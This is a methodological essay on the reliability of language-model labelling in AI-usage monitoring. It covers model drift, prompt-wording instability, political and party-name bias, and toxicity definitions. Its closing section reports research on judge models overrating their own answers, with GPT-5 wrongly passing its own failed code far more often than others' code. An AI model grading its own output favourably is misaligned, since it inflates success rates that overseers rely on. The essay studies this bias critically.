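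Significance tests don't account for a change of labelling model. Anthropic reports that the schooling needed to understand people's prompts fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years between November and February, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value accounts only for random variation in which conversations were sampled. It would be just as small if the drop had come from a new model scoring every prompt 0.3 years lower.

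Comparisons within one period are safer. Anthropic found that the success rate of conversations was about 5 percentage points higher for people who had used Claude for at least six months than for newer users. The same model labelled both groups' conversations, so a general tendency to overrate success mostly cancels out, although a tendency to overrate it more for articulate users would not.

Running totals are more vulnerable to a change of labelling model. By combining all its samples, Anthropic calculates that Claude has been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations, up from 36% in the first study. A task stays in that total once any labelling model has found it often enough, so each new model can add mistakes but cannot remove earlier ones. The figure barely moved in February 2026, which suggests that these mistakes now add little, but they may explain some of the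 earlier growth.

### Why freezing the model is not enough

Using the same model indefinitely avoids drift caused by replacement, but the model's error rates can still change as the material it labels changes.

In another invented case, 40% of conversations are truly automated every year. A frozen model at first catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so it reports 36% + 6% = 42%. Then people begin to phrase requests in new ways or use new products, and the model catches only 80%. It now reports 32% + 6% = 38%. The series has dropped by 4 points although neither the model nor the true share has changed. Baranski and colleagues' bargaining experiment, in which the models could not handle the players' shorthand, shows how easily this could happen.

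Even if a labelling model is kept unchanged and its error rates stay constant, it understates real changes, because its bias depends on the true share. For the same reason, relabelling the old sample with the new model can give a different estimate of the trend than relabelling the new sample with the old model.

Anthropic notes that a year earlier most Claude sessions were conversations, whereas more and more are now long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. The original codebook defined "Directive" use by minimal interaction, so the category includes both a one-line request to translate a paragraph and a one-line request that starts hours of work. Anthropic expects that classifying Claude's work "will remain a moving target".

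Relabelling a fixed set of old texts can't expose this problem, because the frozen model will give them much the same labels as before. A series therefore needs two samples. The first is an overlap sample that both the old model and the new one label, which measures drift and requires no human coders. The second is a fresh sample of conversations from each period that people label, and comparing their labels with the model's shows whether the model's errors have changed.

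Existing guidelines mostly describe a hybrid of the two, a fixed set of texts that people have coded once. *OLAF* (2025), a framework for labelling in software engineering research, recommends keeping 50 to 100 items coded by at least two experts and relabelling them whenever the model, prompt or settings change. It also recommends reporting how much agreement with the experts and the distribution of labels have changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) proposes a similar "audit set". In its template, a fall in kappa from 0.61 to 0.58 after a model update counts as a pass, and a fall to 0.53 triggers a warning.

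A set that small can catch a model that fails at the task, but it would probably miss drift that matters for a trend. Suppose two models disagree on one conversation in ten, and the disagreements shift the share by 4 points. On 100 items, the standard error of that shift is about 3 points, so the shift could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 items, the standard error is about 1 point. A tolerance for kappa is also the wrong test for a share, since kappa doesn't measure the direction of the errors. *OLAF*'s check on the distribution of labels is better suited, provided the set is large enough.

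Large overlap samples are practical because a model does the labelling and no person has to read them. The main constraint is what the company has kept. To measure the drift after the switch, it must either label old conversations with the new model, though it may have deleted them to protect privacy, or label new conversations with the old model. A company that will keep neither the old conversations nor the old model has to run both models on the same conversations before it retires the old model or deletes the conversations.

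### Different behaviour under one name

An overlap sample works only if the publisher knows when its model has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. Many codebook prompts include that instruction. A researcher who requested "GPT-4" that spring and summer without specifying a version could have had one dataset labelled by two different versions of the model.

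Vendors now commonly offer dated versions, which make this easier to avoid, but the systems that run a model can still change its output. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults in the systems that run Claude, which had intermittently lowered the quality of its answers for several weeks that summer. Recording the version name would not have revealed these faults. Fang and colleagues treat recording the version and the prompt as helpful but not sufficient.

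Regularly relabelling the same texts would catch such changes, but few studies have done it for long. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, had eight model set-ups score 100 sentences on three consecutive days in August 2024. Sentiment scores were almost identical from day to day, with an intraclass correlation of at least 0.99 for every set-up. Sarcasm scores were much less stable (0.30 for GPT-4), and Gemini's political scores did not agree across days (−0.41). Three days is too short to show the effect of updates, but the results show that researchers need to know how much labels normally vary before they attribute a change to the vendor, and that for a category like sarcasm this normal variation may hide a real change.

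### When the old model is gone

Vendors also withdraw old models. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024), in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?*, contrast this with losing a human coder, whom a researcher can replace by training someone else with the same guidelines. Nobody outside the company can recreate a withdrawn model, and its successor may label differently. Staying with one vendor offers little protection, because different generations of Google's models disagreed about exposure ratings roughly as much as rival companies' models did.

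Researchers can use SILICON, a procedure proposed by Cheng and colleagues, to prepare for the loss of a labelling model. They first reduce errors unrelated to the choice of model by refining the guidelines over several rounds, getting reference labels from people who took part in that refinement, and settling on a prompt. On six tasks, refined guidelines raised kappa between GPT-4o and the experts by 0.1 to 0.5. If the guidelines are vague, two models will disagree for that reason alone, and researchers can't tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

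The researchers then look for a backup among open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and keep. Every model labels the same items, and a logistic regression estimates how the odds of matching the reference label depend on the model:

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{match}_{im}) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_m$$

Here $i$ is an item, $m$ is a model, and $\alpha_m$ is the model's difference from a baseline model, whose own $\alpha$ is zero. The standard errors allow for all the models facing the same items, some of which are hard for every model. Cheng and colleagues regard a task as reproducible if the confidence interval for the difference between the original model and an open-weight one includes zero. They tested nine tasks from management research, such as sorting business proposals and detecting complaints in customer service dialogues. On every task where a closed model did best,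 at least one open-weight model showed no detectable difference from it.

That is encouraging, but it does not show that the models are equivalent. Cheng and colleagues themselves interpret an interval that includes zero as insufficient evidence of a difference. Their expert-coded samples had 200 to 300 documents. If two models differ in correctness on a fifth of 300 documents, the margin of error on the gap between their accuracies is about 5 percentage points either way, so the test could easily miss a backup that is 4 points worse. Trying several open-weight models also makes it more likely that at least one will pass. A stricter test would set the largest acceptable gap beforehand and require the whole interval to fall within it.

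The more serious limitation for monitoring is that SILICON's test compares how often models are right but not the direction of their errors. Two equally accurate models can report shares 15 points apart, as in the invented table of 1,000 conversations, and the test would find no difference between them. Anyone publishing trends would also need to test the difference between the shares, which requires only the overlap sample.

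The reference labels also have to be good. On the dialogue task, agreement (kappa) was 0.61 among the experts and only 0.23 among the crowd workers, yet the models mostly agreed better with the crowd workers. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models and crowd workers make the same mistakes. A backup tested against the crowd workers' labels could therefore pass because it shares their errors.

### Are open-weight models the answer?

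An open-weight model suits a monitoring series because no vendor can withdraw it or update it unannounced, and researchers can still run the same file in ten years. A company can also run it on its own machines without sending users' chats elsewhere. Outsiders who can't see the chats could at least study the model, for example by testing it on public conversations to learn the direction of its errors.

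Saving a model's weights does not guarantee that it will keep producing the same labels. The *Variance-Aware* template attributes its drop in kappa to 0.53 to a change in precision, the number of digits used to store each of the model's parameters. Fang and colleagues also warn about small variations in settings and computing environments, for both open and proprietary models. An archive should therefore include the software and settings along with the weights, and a set of texts with their original labels, so that later users can check whether they can reproduce the old results.

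An open-weight model goes out of date like any other frozen model. Its labels may stay reproducible for decades while becoming less valid, as people adopt products and expressions it has never seen. Cheng and colleagues found that no single model was best at every task, so a publisher that commits to one for continuity will probably get worse labels in some categories from the start.

A publisher can keep both continuity and accuracy by using two models. The best current model would supply the headline share, and an archived open-weight model would label a subsample each time. A jump in the first series but not the second would suggest that the replacement caused it. Economists face a similar problem when the basket behind a price index changes, and they link the old and new series using a period covered by both. Small errors in each link accumulate over the length of the trend. Anthropic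 has disclosed three replacements of the Index's labelling model in the main text and footnotes of its reports, and has given the size of the gap for one of them.

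## How much do prompt wording and repeated runs change the labels?

The same model can produce different labels when a prompt is rerun or paraphrased. *OLAF* gives "bug fix" and "defect repair" as an example of a paraphrase. A rerun or a true paraphrase doesn't change the construct being measured, so any difference in the labels is error. Changing a definition in the codebook, for example by moving a kind of request from "Feedback Loop" to "Task Iteration", does change the construct, so the old and new figures could both be accurate under their own definitions.

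Rewording a prompt can easily change a category's definition by accident. If the prompt doesn't define its categories, the model has to supply the definitions, and a small rewording may lead it to supply different ones. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) describes writing a codebook before prompting as an important step that researchers often overlook.

### Running the same prompt again

A model sometimes gives the same text different labels on different runs, even at a temperature of zero, where it should always output the most probable next word. *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) cites studies that ran one prompt on the same texts 30 to 50 times and found that 8–12% of classifications changed between runs.

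Rounding is one reason repeated runs can give different labels. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model does many such sums in parallel, and the order can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny and change the label only when two labels are almost equally probable. If the model writes out its reasoning first, though, one different word early on can lead to a different answer.

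*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a January 2026 study from Bocconi University, measured this variation by asking GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models was better and recording the probability it gave to the first. The probability ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and it varied as widely at temperature zero. The first option was always more probable, so every run at temperature zero would have produced the same label. At a temperature of 1, where the model picks each answer in proportion to its probability, the other label would have appeared in 8% to 32% of runs. A temperature of zero can therefore hide how uncertain a label is.

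Variation between runs has little effect on a share calculated from many texts. If a tenth of the labels differ between two runs, and the changes are equally likely to go in either direction, the two shares will typically differ by about 1 percentage point on 1,000 conversations, 0.03 points on a million, and 2.6 points on a validation sample of 150. Small accuracy checks like Anthropic's could therefore give noticeably different results if repeated.

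### Rewording the question

The Bocconi study found that small design choices can shift labels by 12 to 85 percentage points. It attributes the instability to five sources: vague constructs, the wording and layout of the prompt, differences between models, the extraction of a label from the model's output, and the computing system together with the method of combining labels. In most of the prompt experiments, the researchers changed the prompt while keeping one pair of business descriptions fixed, and collected 20 answers per prompt version at a temperature of 1.

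| Change to the prompt | Shift in the answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 3 (not significant) |
| Restructuring the clauses | 8 to 28, depending on the comparison |
| Naming Peter Thiel or Elon Musk as a backer instead of an unknown person | 13 |
| Asking which is better written instead of which is more likely to succeed | 13 |
| Answering as the founder instead of an investor | 16 |
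| Answering as an environmental activist instead of the founder | 85 |

Only the first two rows are paraphrases. Asking about writing quality clearly changes what the label measures, and the activist role probably does too, since a model may take "succeed" to mean something different for an activist. The range for paraphrases is therefore about 3 to 28 points.

Those figures also come from a single pair of texts and a question that gave no criteria for success. They show how much one label can change. A share calculated from thousands of texts would probably change less, because many texts have an obvious answer under any wording.

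The answer format also affects the labels. GPT-4o-mini nearly always answered "No" to a yes-or-no question about whether the first of two business models was better, but it leaned towards "Yes" when it answered on a five-point scale or gave a probability. Scores for ten qualities of a business plan also changed depending on whether the model rated them separately or all at once. A monitoring prompt that asks for purpose, autonomy and success together could therefore produce different labels than separate prompts would.

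The study recommends labelling each text many times, with different paraphrases of the prompt. For a single label, the minimum is three paraphrases, with ten runs of each on one model, or 30 labels per text. The recommended number is 120 to 200 labels, from three to five paraphrases with 20 runs of each on two models. The researcher combines the runs of each paraphrase by majority vote, then combines the paraphrases, and finally the models. If agreement (kappa) between paraphrases or models is below 0.4, people should review the texts or the researcher should revise the design.

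How to divide a fixed budget between paraphrases and runs is a question the study leaves open, but some simple arithmetic favours paraphrases. Let $\sigma_w^2$ be the variance between wordings and $\sigma_r^2$ the variance between runs of one wording. With one model, the variance of a text's average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{P \times S}$$

Three paraphrases run ten times each and thirty paraphrases run once each both produce 30 labels, so the variance from noise between runs is the same. The variance from wording is ten times smaller with thirty paraphrases. Using more paraphrases matters even more for a published share, because noise between runs averages out across conversations, while a wording that makes the model stricter affects all of them. Repeated runs are more useful for finding ambiguous texts that a person should read.

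### Scoring the stability of a prompt

*Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2024) proposes a test that researchers can run before paying anyone to label texts by hand.

1. The researcher writes a prompt and has the model label up to 500 texts with it 30 times. Each run counts as a separate rater, and Krippendorff's alpha across the runs gives the stability within the prompt.
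2. A separate program, PEGASUS, writes ten paraphrases of the prompt. The instruction about the form of the answer stays fixed.
3. The model labels the same texts with each paraphrase. Each paraphrase now counts as a rater, and alpha across them gives the stability between prompts.
4. The researcher repeats steps 2 and 3 at 25 settings of PEGASUS's own temperature. Low settings give close rewordings, and high ones give looser and sometimes garbled versions.

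Barrie and colleagues borrow a rough benchmark of 0.8 from research with human coders, and stress that it is not a strict pass mark. They care most about the low temperature settings, because paraphrases generated at higher temperatures can be too garbled to describe the same task.

In a small invented example, three paraphrases label ten conversations as automated or not:

| Conversation | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B | Paraphrase C |
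|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | automated | automated | automated |
| 5 to 8 | not | not | not |
| 9 | automated | automated | not |
| 10 | automated | not | not |

Alpha compares the observed disagreement, $D_o$, with the disagreement expected by chance, $D_e$:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Each conversation has three pairs of labels, which makes 30 pairs. The labels differ in 4 of them, so $D_o$ is 4/30, or 0.133. Half of the 30 labels are "automated", so two labels drawn at random from the pool would differ with probability (2 × 15 × 15) / (30 × 29), or 0.517. Alpha is 1 − 0.133 / 0.517 = 0.74, a little below the benchmark.

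The automated share is 60%, 50% and 40% under the three paraphrases. Alpha, like kappa, doesn't show such a gap, so anyone publishing a share should also compare it across wordings.

Barrie and colleagues tried the method on twelve labelling tasks, mainly with GPT-3.5, for about $158 in total. Most tasks were stable when they repeated one prompt. When they paraphrased the prompt, stability fell quickly for judging the tone of news articles, judging attitudes in tweets, and predicting people's votes from profiles with the political details removed. In sorting survey answers by issue, much of the apparent instability came from model outputs in the wrong format, and agreement rose sharply once the researchers removed these. High stability is evidence that the labels are reliable, but not that they are correct.

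### Do better codebooks help?

Çelebi and Penczynski tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, with three codebooks from experimental economics. One codebook covers whether a message contains a promise, and the other two cover how many steps ahead a player thinks about other players' choices. Çelebi and Penczynski compared prompts that described the categories in one line with prompts that included the full codebook, with its detailed definitions and background theory.

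Replacing the one-line prompt with the full codebook barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on promises (73% to 74%), presumably because the model had already learned what a promise is. Adding worked examples to the codebook raised it to 88%. For strategic thinking, the codebook raised accuracy from 47% to 81% in one dataset and from 50% to 81% in the other. Longer reasoning did not make up for missing definitions, and with the one-line prompt it lowered accuracy by 11.5 points in one of the strategic-thinking datasets.

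Rewording mattered much less when Çelebi and Penczynski translated the codebooks into Turkish or German and back again. In prompts without worked examples, this changed accuracy by less than one point for every model. They suggest that earlier studies found large wording effects because the prompts were too vague or the models too small, which fits the Bocconi study's undefined question. If they are right, labels that change when a prompt is reworded are a sign that the codebook needs more detail. But they measured accuracy only on texts where two human coders had agreed, which leaves out many of the borderline texts whose labels are most likely to change.

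Accuracy can also stay the same while many labels change. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on sorting political events from news reports into 15 categories. Under the codebook's rules, announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, carrying it out as a protest, and ending it as yielding. The average F1 score was 0.457 with category names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with the full codebook, which included examples and rules for difficult cases. When the models just had to separate cooperation from conflict, the full codebook raised the score by only 0.02.

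He and colleagues then reversed the order of the entries in the fullest codebook without changing any definitions. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.619 to 0.625, but 21.2% of the labels did. Checking only accuracy would have missed this, and the share of labels in any single category could have shifted. The researchers did not measure the effect on later analyses. Çelebi and Penczynski found that smaller models are more sensitive to presentation, so 21% is probably an overestimate for a leading model.

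He and colleagues also tested whether the models followed the definitions or the familiar category names, for example by attaching the definition of "protest" to the name "mobilize". Scores fell below 0.2. That seems to support Halterman and Keith's worry that a model may apply its own idea of a category, but the altered prompts still used the original names in places, so the models received conflicting instructions.

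Nakamura and colleagues found that when models used the original researchers' detailed codebooks, capable models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but weaker models did not do so consistently.

### Two questions in one score

The UK government agency Skills England got unstable scores while building the UK Standard Skills Classification, published in April 2026. The classification is meant to provide a common language for the skills, tasks and knowledge that jobs require, according to Skills England's *Executive summary introduction and acknowledgements* (2026). An early version of the links between occupations and skills gave each pair a single importance score.

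*Appendix B* (2026) reports that even the latest models, such as GPT-5.4, gave significantly different scores across runs of the same prompt on the same data. It also notes that occupations are broad. Application developers, for example, use different programming languages, so a skill can be vital in some of their jobs and irrelevant in others.

The revised prompt has the model rate separately how likely a job in the occupation is to require the skill and how important the skill is where a job does require it. Suppose 15% of application developers need a particular programming tool, and it is essential to those developers' work. Under the old prompt, scores of 15 and 90 would both be defensible, whereas under the new one the model can give both numbers. The team found that the new scores were significantly more consistent and closer to independent ratings of importance, though *Appendix B*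 gives no figures for either improvement.

Averaging many runs of the old prompt would have produced a steadier number, but that number would have mixed two different quantities. Unstable labels can therefore help show which parts of a codebook need work. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses differences between models in a similar way, to choose which cases experts should consider when they revise a codebook.

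### Why wording matters for one result but not on average

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that, across 2,361 hypotheses, prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion. It also found that choosing among models and a handful of prompt paraphrases could make almost any result look statistically significant. Both can be true because rewording a prompt can change individual results without making conclusions more or less reliable overall.

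In this invented example, three studies use two wordings. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, so it counts as significant if it is above 1.96.

| Study | Real effect? | Estimate with wording A | Estimate with wording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2.1 (wrong conclusion) | 1.8 (right) |
| 2 | No | 1.8 (right) | 2.1 (wrong conclusion) |
| 3 | Yes | 6.0 (right) | 5.7 (right) |

Each wording leads to the wrong conclusion in one of the three studies, so the average risk of error is the same with either. But they are wrong in different studies, so the choice of wording changes the conclusion in two of the three. A researcher who tries both wordings and reports whichever gives a significant result will be wrong in both of those studies.

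Whether a change in prompt wording helps or hurts seems to vary from case to case. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested six open-weight models on four political labelling tasks. Giving the model a role or asking it to reason step by step improved the labels for some combinations of model and task and worsened them for others. They recommend fixing the instructions before comparing models, and testing any later revision on texts not used to develop it.

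A small average effect of prompt wording across thousands of hypotheses doesn't rule out a large effect on a single result, such as a published share of automated conversations, which usually comes from one prompt. Outsiders could test this by running several paraphrases of Anthropic's published classification prompt on WildChat's public conversations and seeing how much the share changes.

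## Do the labels lean politically or favour the model's maker?

Rewording a prompt shifts labels in directions that are hard to predict, but a lean towards a political side or the model's maker shifts them the same way every time, so neither repeated runs nor paraphrases would reveal it. This matters because much of what governments want to know about AI is politically contested, including whether chatbots push people towards one side, how much hate speech AI tools produce, and what the public thinks of AI companies. If a model recognised persuasion more readily when it came from one party's supporters, its labels would understate how much the other party's supporters use it.

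Language models have often given left-of-centre answers to political questionnaires, but this doesn't prove that their labels lean left. People with strong views can apply a codebook fairly, and a model can misread one side's vocabulary even if it has no detectable opinions. Researchers have to test the labels themselves, for instance by changing only a text's apparent author to see whether the label changes, or by checking whether errors fall more heavily on one side.

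A prompt can make a model's labels politically biased. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) gave models left-wing or right-wing personas and asked them to detect hate speech. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, found more hate speech with a left-wing persona, whichever political group the text attacked. Two larger models became more sensitive to attacks on their persona's own side. But a monitoring prompt doesn't normally assign a political persona, so these results don't show how a model labels by default.

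### The same sentence with a party's name

In 2018 the political scientists Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer tested whether party names influence human coders. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) repeated the experiment in *LLMs as annotators* with two GPT models and two Llama models, using 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. Each model labelled every statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration, once with no party named and once with each of four parties named, as in "We Greens stand for...".

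The party's name alone changed the labels. The table shows the change in each label's probability, in percentage points, compared with the same statement without a party.

| Party named | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

Identical sentences would therefore look about 30 points more positive when attributed to the Greens than when attributed to the Freedom Party. The human coders also reacted to those two names, though less strongly overall, and did not react to the names of the two centrist parties. When a statement already sounded negative and carried the Freedom Party's name, the models called it negative nearly every time, while the human coders did so 80% of the time.

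The models shifted their labels for each party towards that party's reputation, so I would not call this a left-wing or right-wing lean. It is not always a mistake either. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example of a politician promising to "take care of the situation with the immigrants", which means different things from different parties. The party's name is useful evidence if a study is measuring what the party intends, but a source of error if it is measuring what the sentence says. In the second case, a study comparing the parties' language would partly be measuring their existing reputations.

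Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But party names made no systematic difference on 200 statements about less divisive subjects, so the effect seems to occur only on issues where the parties' positions are well known. AI is becoming such an issue in the United States, where Fortune (2025) describes an intensifying campaign by the Trump administration against "woke AI".

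A simple check is to label the texts twice, with and without the names. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* recommends this after a study in which models judged identical texts differently when told who had written them, and showed a strong bias against Chinese authors. Removing names from a chat may lose information, because they are often part of what the user means, but a large difference between the two sets of labels would still be a reason to suspect bias.

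### Errors that point in different directions

Models also seem to exaggerate political cues when they judge whole articles. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) used 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides, which rates American media for slant, had labelled left, centre or right. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B labelled the same articles, and Chatterjee estimated how much a warmer tone towards a topic shifted each rater's label.

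On six topics, a warmer tone shifted the experts' and the models' labels in the same direction. Warmth towards Donald Trump or the Republican Party moved labels to the right, and warmth towards Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton, the Democratic Party or healthcare moved them to the left. The models' shifts were roughly two to three times as large as the experts'. When the tone about Trump went from fairly cool to fairly warm (the 25th to the 75th percentile), the experts' label moved 0.135 of a category to the right, GPT-4o-mini's moved 0.255 and Llama's moved 0.316. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini (training it further for this task) reduced its shift to 0.158.

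The experts' estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from about zero to 0.27. Llama also produced the tone scores, so an error on an article could affect both the label and the tone score behind its result. That can't explain GPT-4o-mini's figure, which is nearly as inflated.

Even within one task, the direction of a model's errors can vary by topic. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) had several models classify news articles as left, right or centre. Their mistakes leaned right on articles about elections. On race and racism, the mistakes of every model except GPT leaned left, and on abortion the mistakes had no significant lean. An average over all topics could be near zero and hide these differences.

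Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found opposite errors in different models. Kotte used three small open-weight models to label tweets from a public benchmark, then compared the resulting shares with those from the benchmark's human labels.

| Share of tweets | Human labels | Zephyr | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.0% | 43.0% | 75.2% | 70.6% |
| Against abortion | 67.5% | 27.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |

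Mistral and Qwen flagged more than half of the harmless tweets as hate speech. Zephyr's total was exactly right only because its errors happened to cancel. It missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones, which balance out when the true share of hate speech is 43%. With the same error rates and a true share of 10%, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets as hate speech. On the related task of spotting offensive language, it missed 73% of the offensive tweets and almost never flagged an inoffensive one.

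Kotte interprets these errors as social-desirability bias, the tendency of survey respondents to give the respectable answer. A model trained to avoid unpleasant statements might label too few tweets offensive, or too many to avoid seeming permissive. This is plausible, but the three models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't establish the cause. They are also much smaller than the models companies use for monitoring, so the sizes of the errors probably don't carry over.

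A model that is too cautious about labelling opinions can look partisan. In the abortion result, all three models moved tweets from "against" to neutral. If a model wrongly labelled 40% of strong opinions on each side as neutral, opponents' share would fall from 67.5% to 40.5% and supporters' from 16.4% to 9.8%, shrinking the gap from 51 points to 31. Opponents of abortion would reasonably complain that the model had undercounted them, even though it had treated both sides alike.

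None of Kotte's prompts fixed the problem in all three models. Adding language about safety and fairness worsened Mistral's count of opponents (37.1%), and letting the model reason first improved the count (53.9%).

### A model's own idea of toxicity

A prompt may fail because the model already has its own definition of what it is labelling. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez tested this in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), using nine models and several collections of online comments, each collection with its own definition of toxic or hateful content. Their plain-language account, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), gives the example of telling another player "you are awful at this". A gaming site may count that as toxic, but a hate speech codebook would not, because it doesn't attack a protected group.

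The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, and measured how close the explanation came to the official definition. Within a given collection, models that gave closer explanations tended to label texts more accurately (a partial correlation of 0.41). Whether a model seemed to have memorised the texts did not predict its accuracy.

They then gave the models the official definition, worked examples, or both. This corrected only 34.8% of the labels that had been wrong under a bare prompt, and 20.8% of the wrong labels in which a model had reported more than 90% confidence.

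Models do follow the codebook to some extent. When the researchers deliberately supplied a definition from a different collection, the labels shifted to match it. Narrow definitions led the models to underestimate toxicity by up to 12 points, and broad ones led them to overestimate it by up to 13. A definition can therefore change the total considerably while leaving many of the individual mistakes in place. Some of those mistakes may be errors in the reference labels, since one of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the right one (82.6% against 82.0%).

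Reported confidence averaged between 85% and 91% whether the definition was right or wrong, so a pipeline that sends only low-confidence labels to a human would miss a badly chosen definition.

Çelebi and Penczynski's results are consistent with this, since a full codebook hardly helped GPT-5.4 label promises, an everyday concept. Several categories used to monitor AI, such as manipulation, companionship and dependence, are also everyday words that people constantly argue about online. Asking the model to define the category before it labels anything takes a minute and would show where its definition differs from the codebook's.

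### Whose judgement do the labels match?

The evidence on demographic groups is more reassuring. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models side with majority groups by comparing three of them with individual human coders on four collections of texts, which people had rated for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness.

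The models mostly didn't favour one group of coders over another. They agreed more with white coders on offensiveness and politeness, and more with non-white coders on one of the toxicity tasks, but the estimated probability of agreeing with any group stayed between 0.46 and 0.55. The best predictor by far of whether a model agreed with a person was how much people disagreed with each other about the text.

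This weakens the idea that the models' labels systematically reflect one group's views, but it leaves the political question open, because Brown and colleagues had data on gender, race and education but not politics. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) found that human coders' labels differed significantly by political identity and gender, for both American images and Dutch texts. Reference labels can therefore lean politically too, and a model that matches them closely may reproduce the lean.

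### Marking one's own product

Developers routinely use their own models to judge whether their products succeed at tasks, behave safely and treat politics fairly. They gain when those products score well, but would gain little from mislabelling tweets about abortion.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is a good case because the company published its method. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with each pair making a request from opposing political sides, such as an argument for and against the same policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two replies were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. The even-handedness scores were:

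| Model tested | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude rated two competitors slightly above itself, which is some evidence against crude favouritism. Anthropic repeated the grading on a subsample with other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%.

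Much of the 92% agreement could be due to chance. If both graders passed about 90% of pairs, close to the average score in the table, they would agree on 82% by chance, and kappa would be about 0.56. The two graders' even-handedness scores correlated at 0.86 across the tested models. But there were only six models, and one scored far below the rest, so the correlation is weak evidence for the order of the top four, which are within three points of each other.

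According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the GPT-5 check covered 250 prompts, and the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of replies that Claude, as a grader, failed because one reply politely avoided the request or one side got a better argued answer. Claude's grading seems closer to the written criteria. But Anthropic wrote those criteria and also trains Claude to discuss politics in the way they reward, so changing the grader would not remove Claude's advantage.

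The set-up may have affected the results more than the grader did. Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every chat, which for Claude include instructions on political balance. It ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic discloses this and says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test, which found less political bias in GPT-5 than in any previous OpenAI model (Axios, *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*, 2025). Each company chose its own definition of bias and had reason to want a good result while the White House was attacking AI companies over politics, though both may well be right about their products.

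### Do models overrate their own output?

Many experiments have found that models rate their own answers too highly. This bias is hard to separate from ordinary error, because a good model may deserve its high ratings and a poor judge may overrate bad answers from any model.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used tasks that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, to compare how often a model wrongly passes its own failures and those of unrelated models. On code, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often, although the base rate was very low and 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8 on code and showed no detectable self-preference on following instructions or on medical conversations. On the medical conversations, GPT-5 rated itself about 4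 points higher than a panel of models did.

Favouritism is one explanation. Another is that a model which misunderstood a problem when writing the code will misunderstand it again when marking that code. Either way, a published success rate will be too high.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most reported self-preference is a by-product of uncertainty. For questions the judge had answered badly, they replaced its answer with an equally bad one from another model. If the judge liked the substitute nearly as much, its preference had little to do with authorship. On average, preference for the substitute accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. The judges were mostly older models, up to GPT-4o.

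A smaller effect does seem to remain, and it is probably related to style. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how judges from four families of open-weight models evaluated the same answers. Answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of their own family, and adjusting for human opinions of their quality didn't reduce this. Each judge could predict its own family's text more easily, and adjusting for this cut the effect by 61%.

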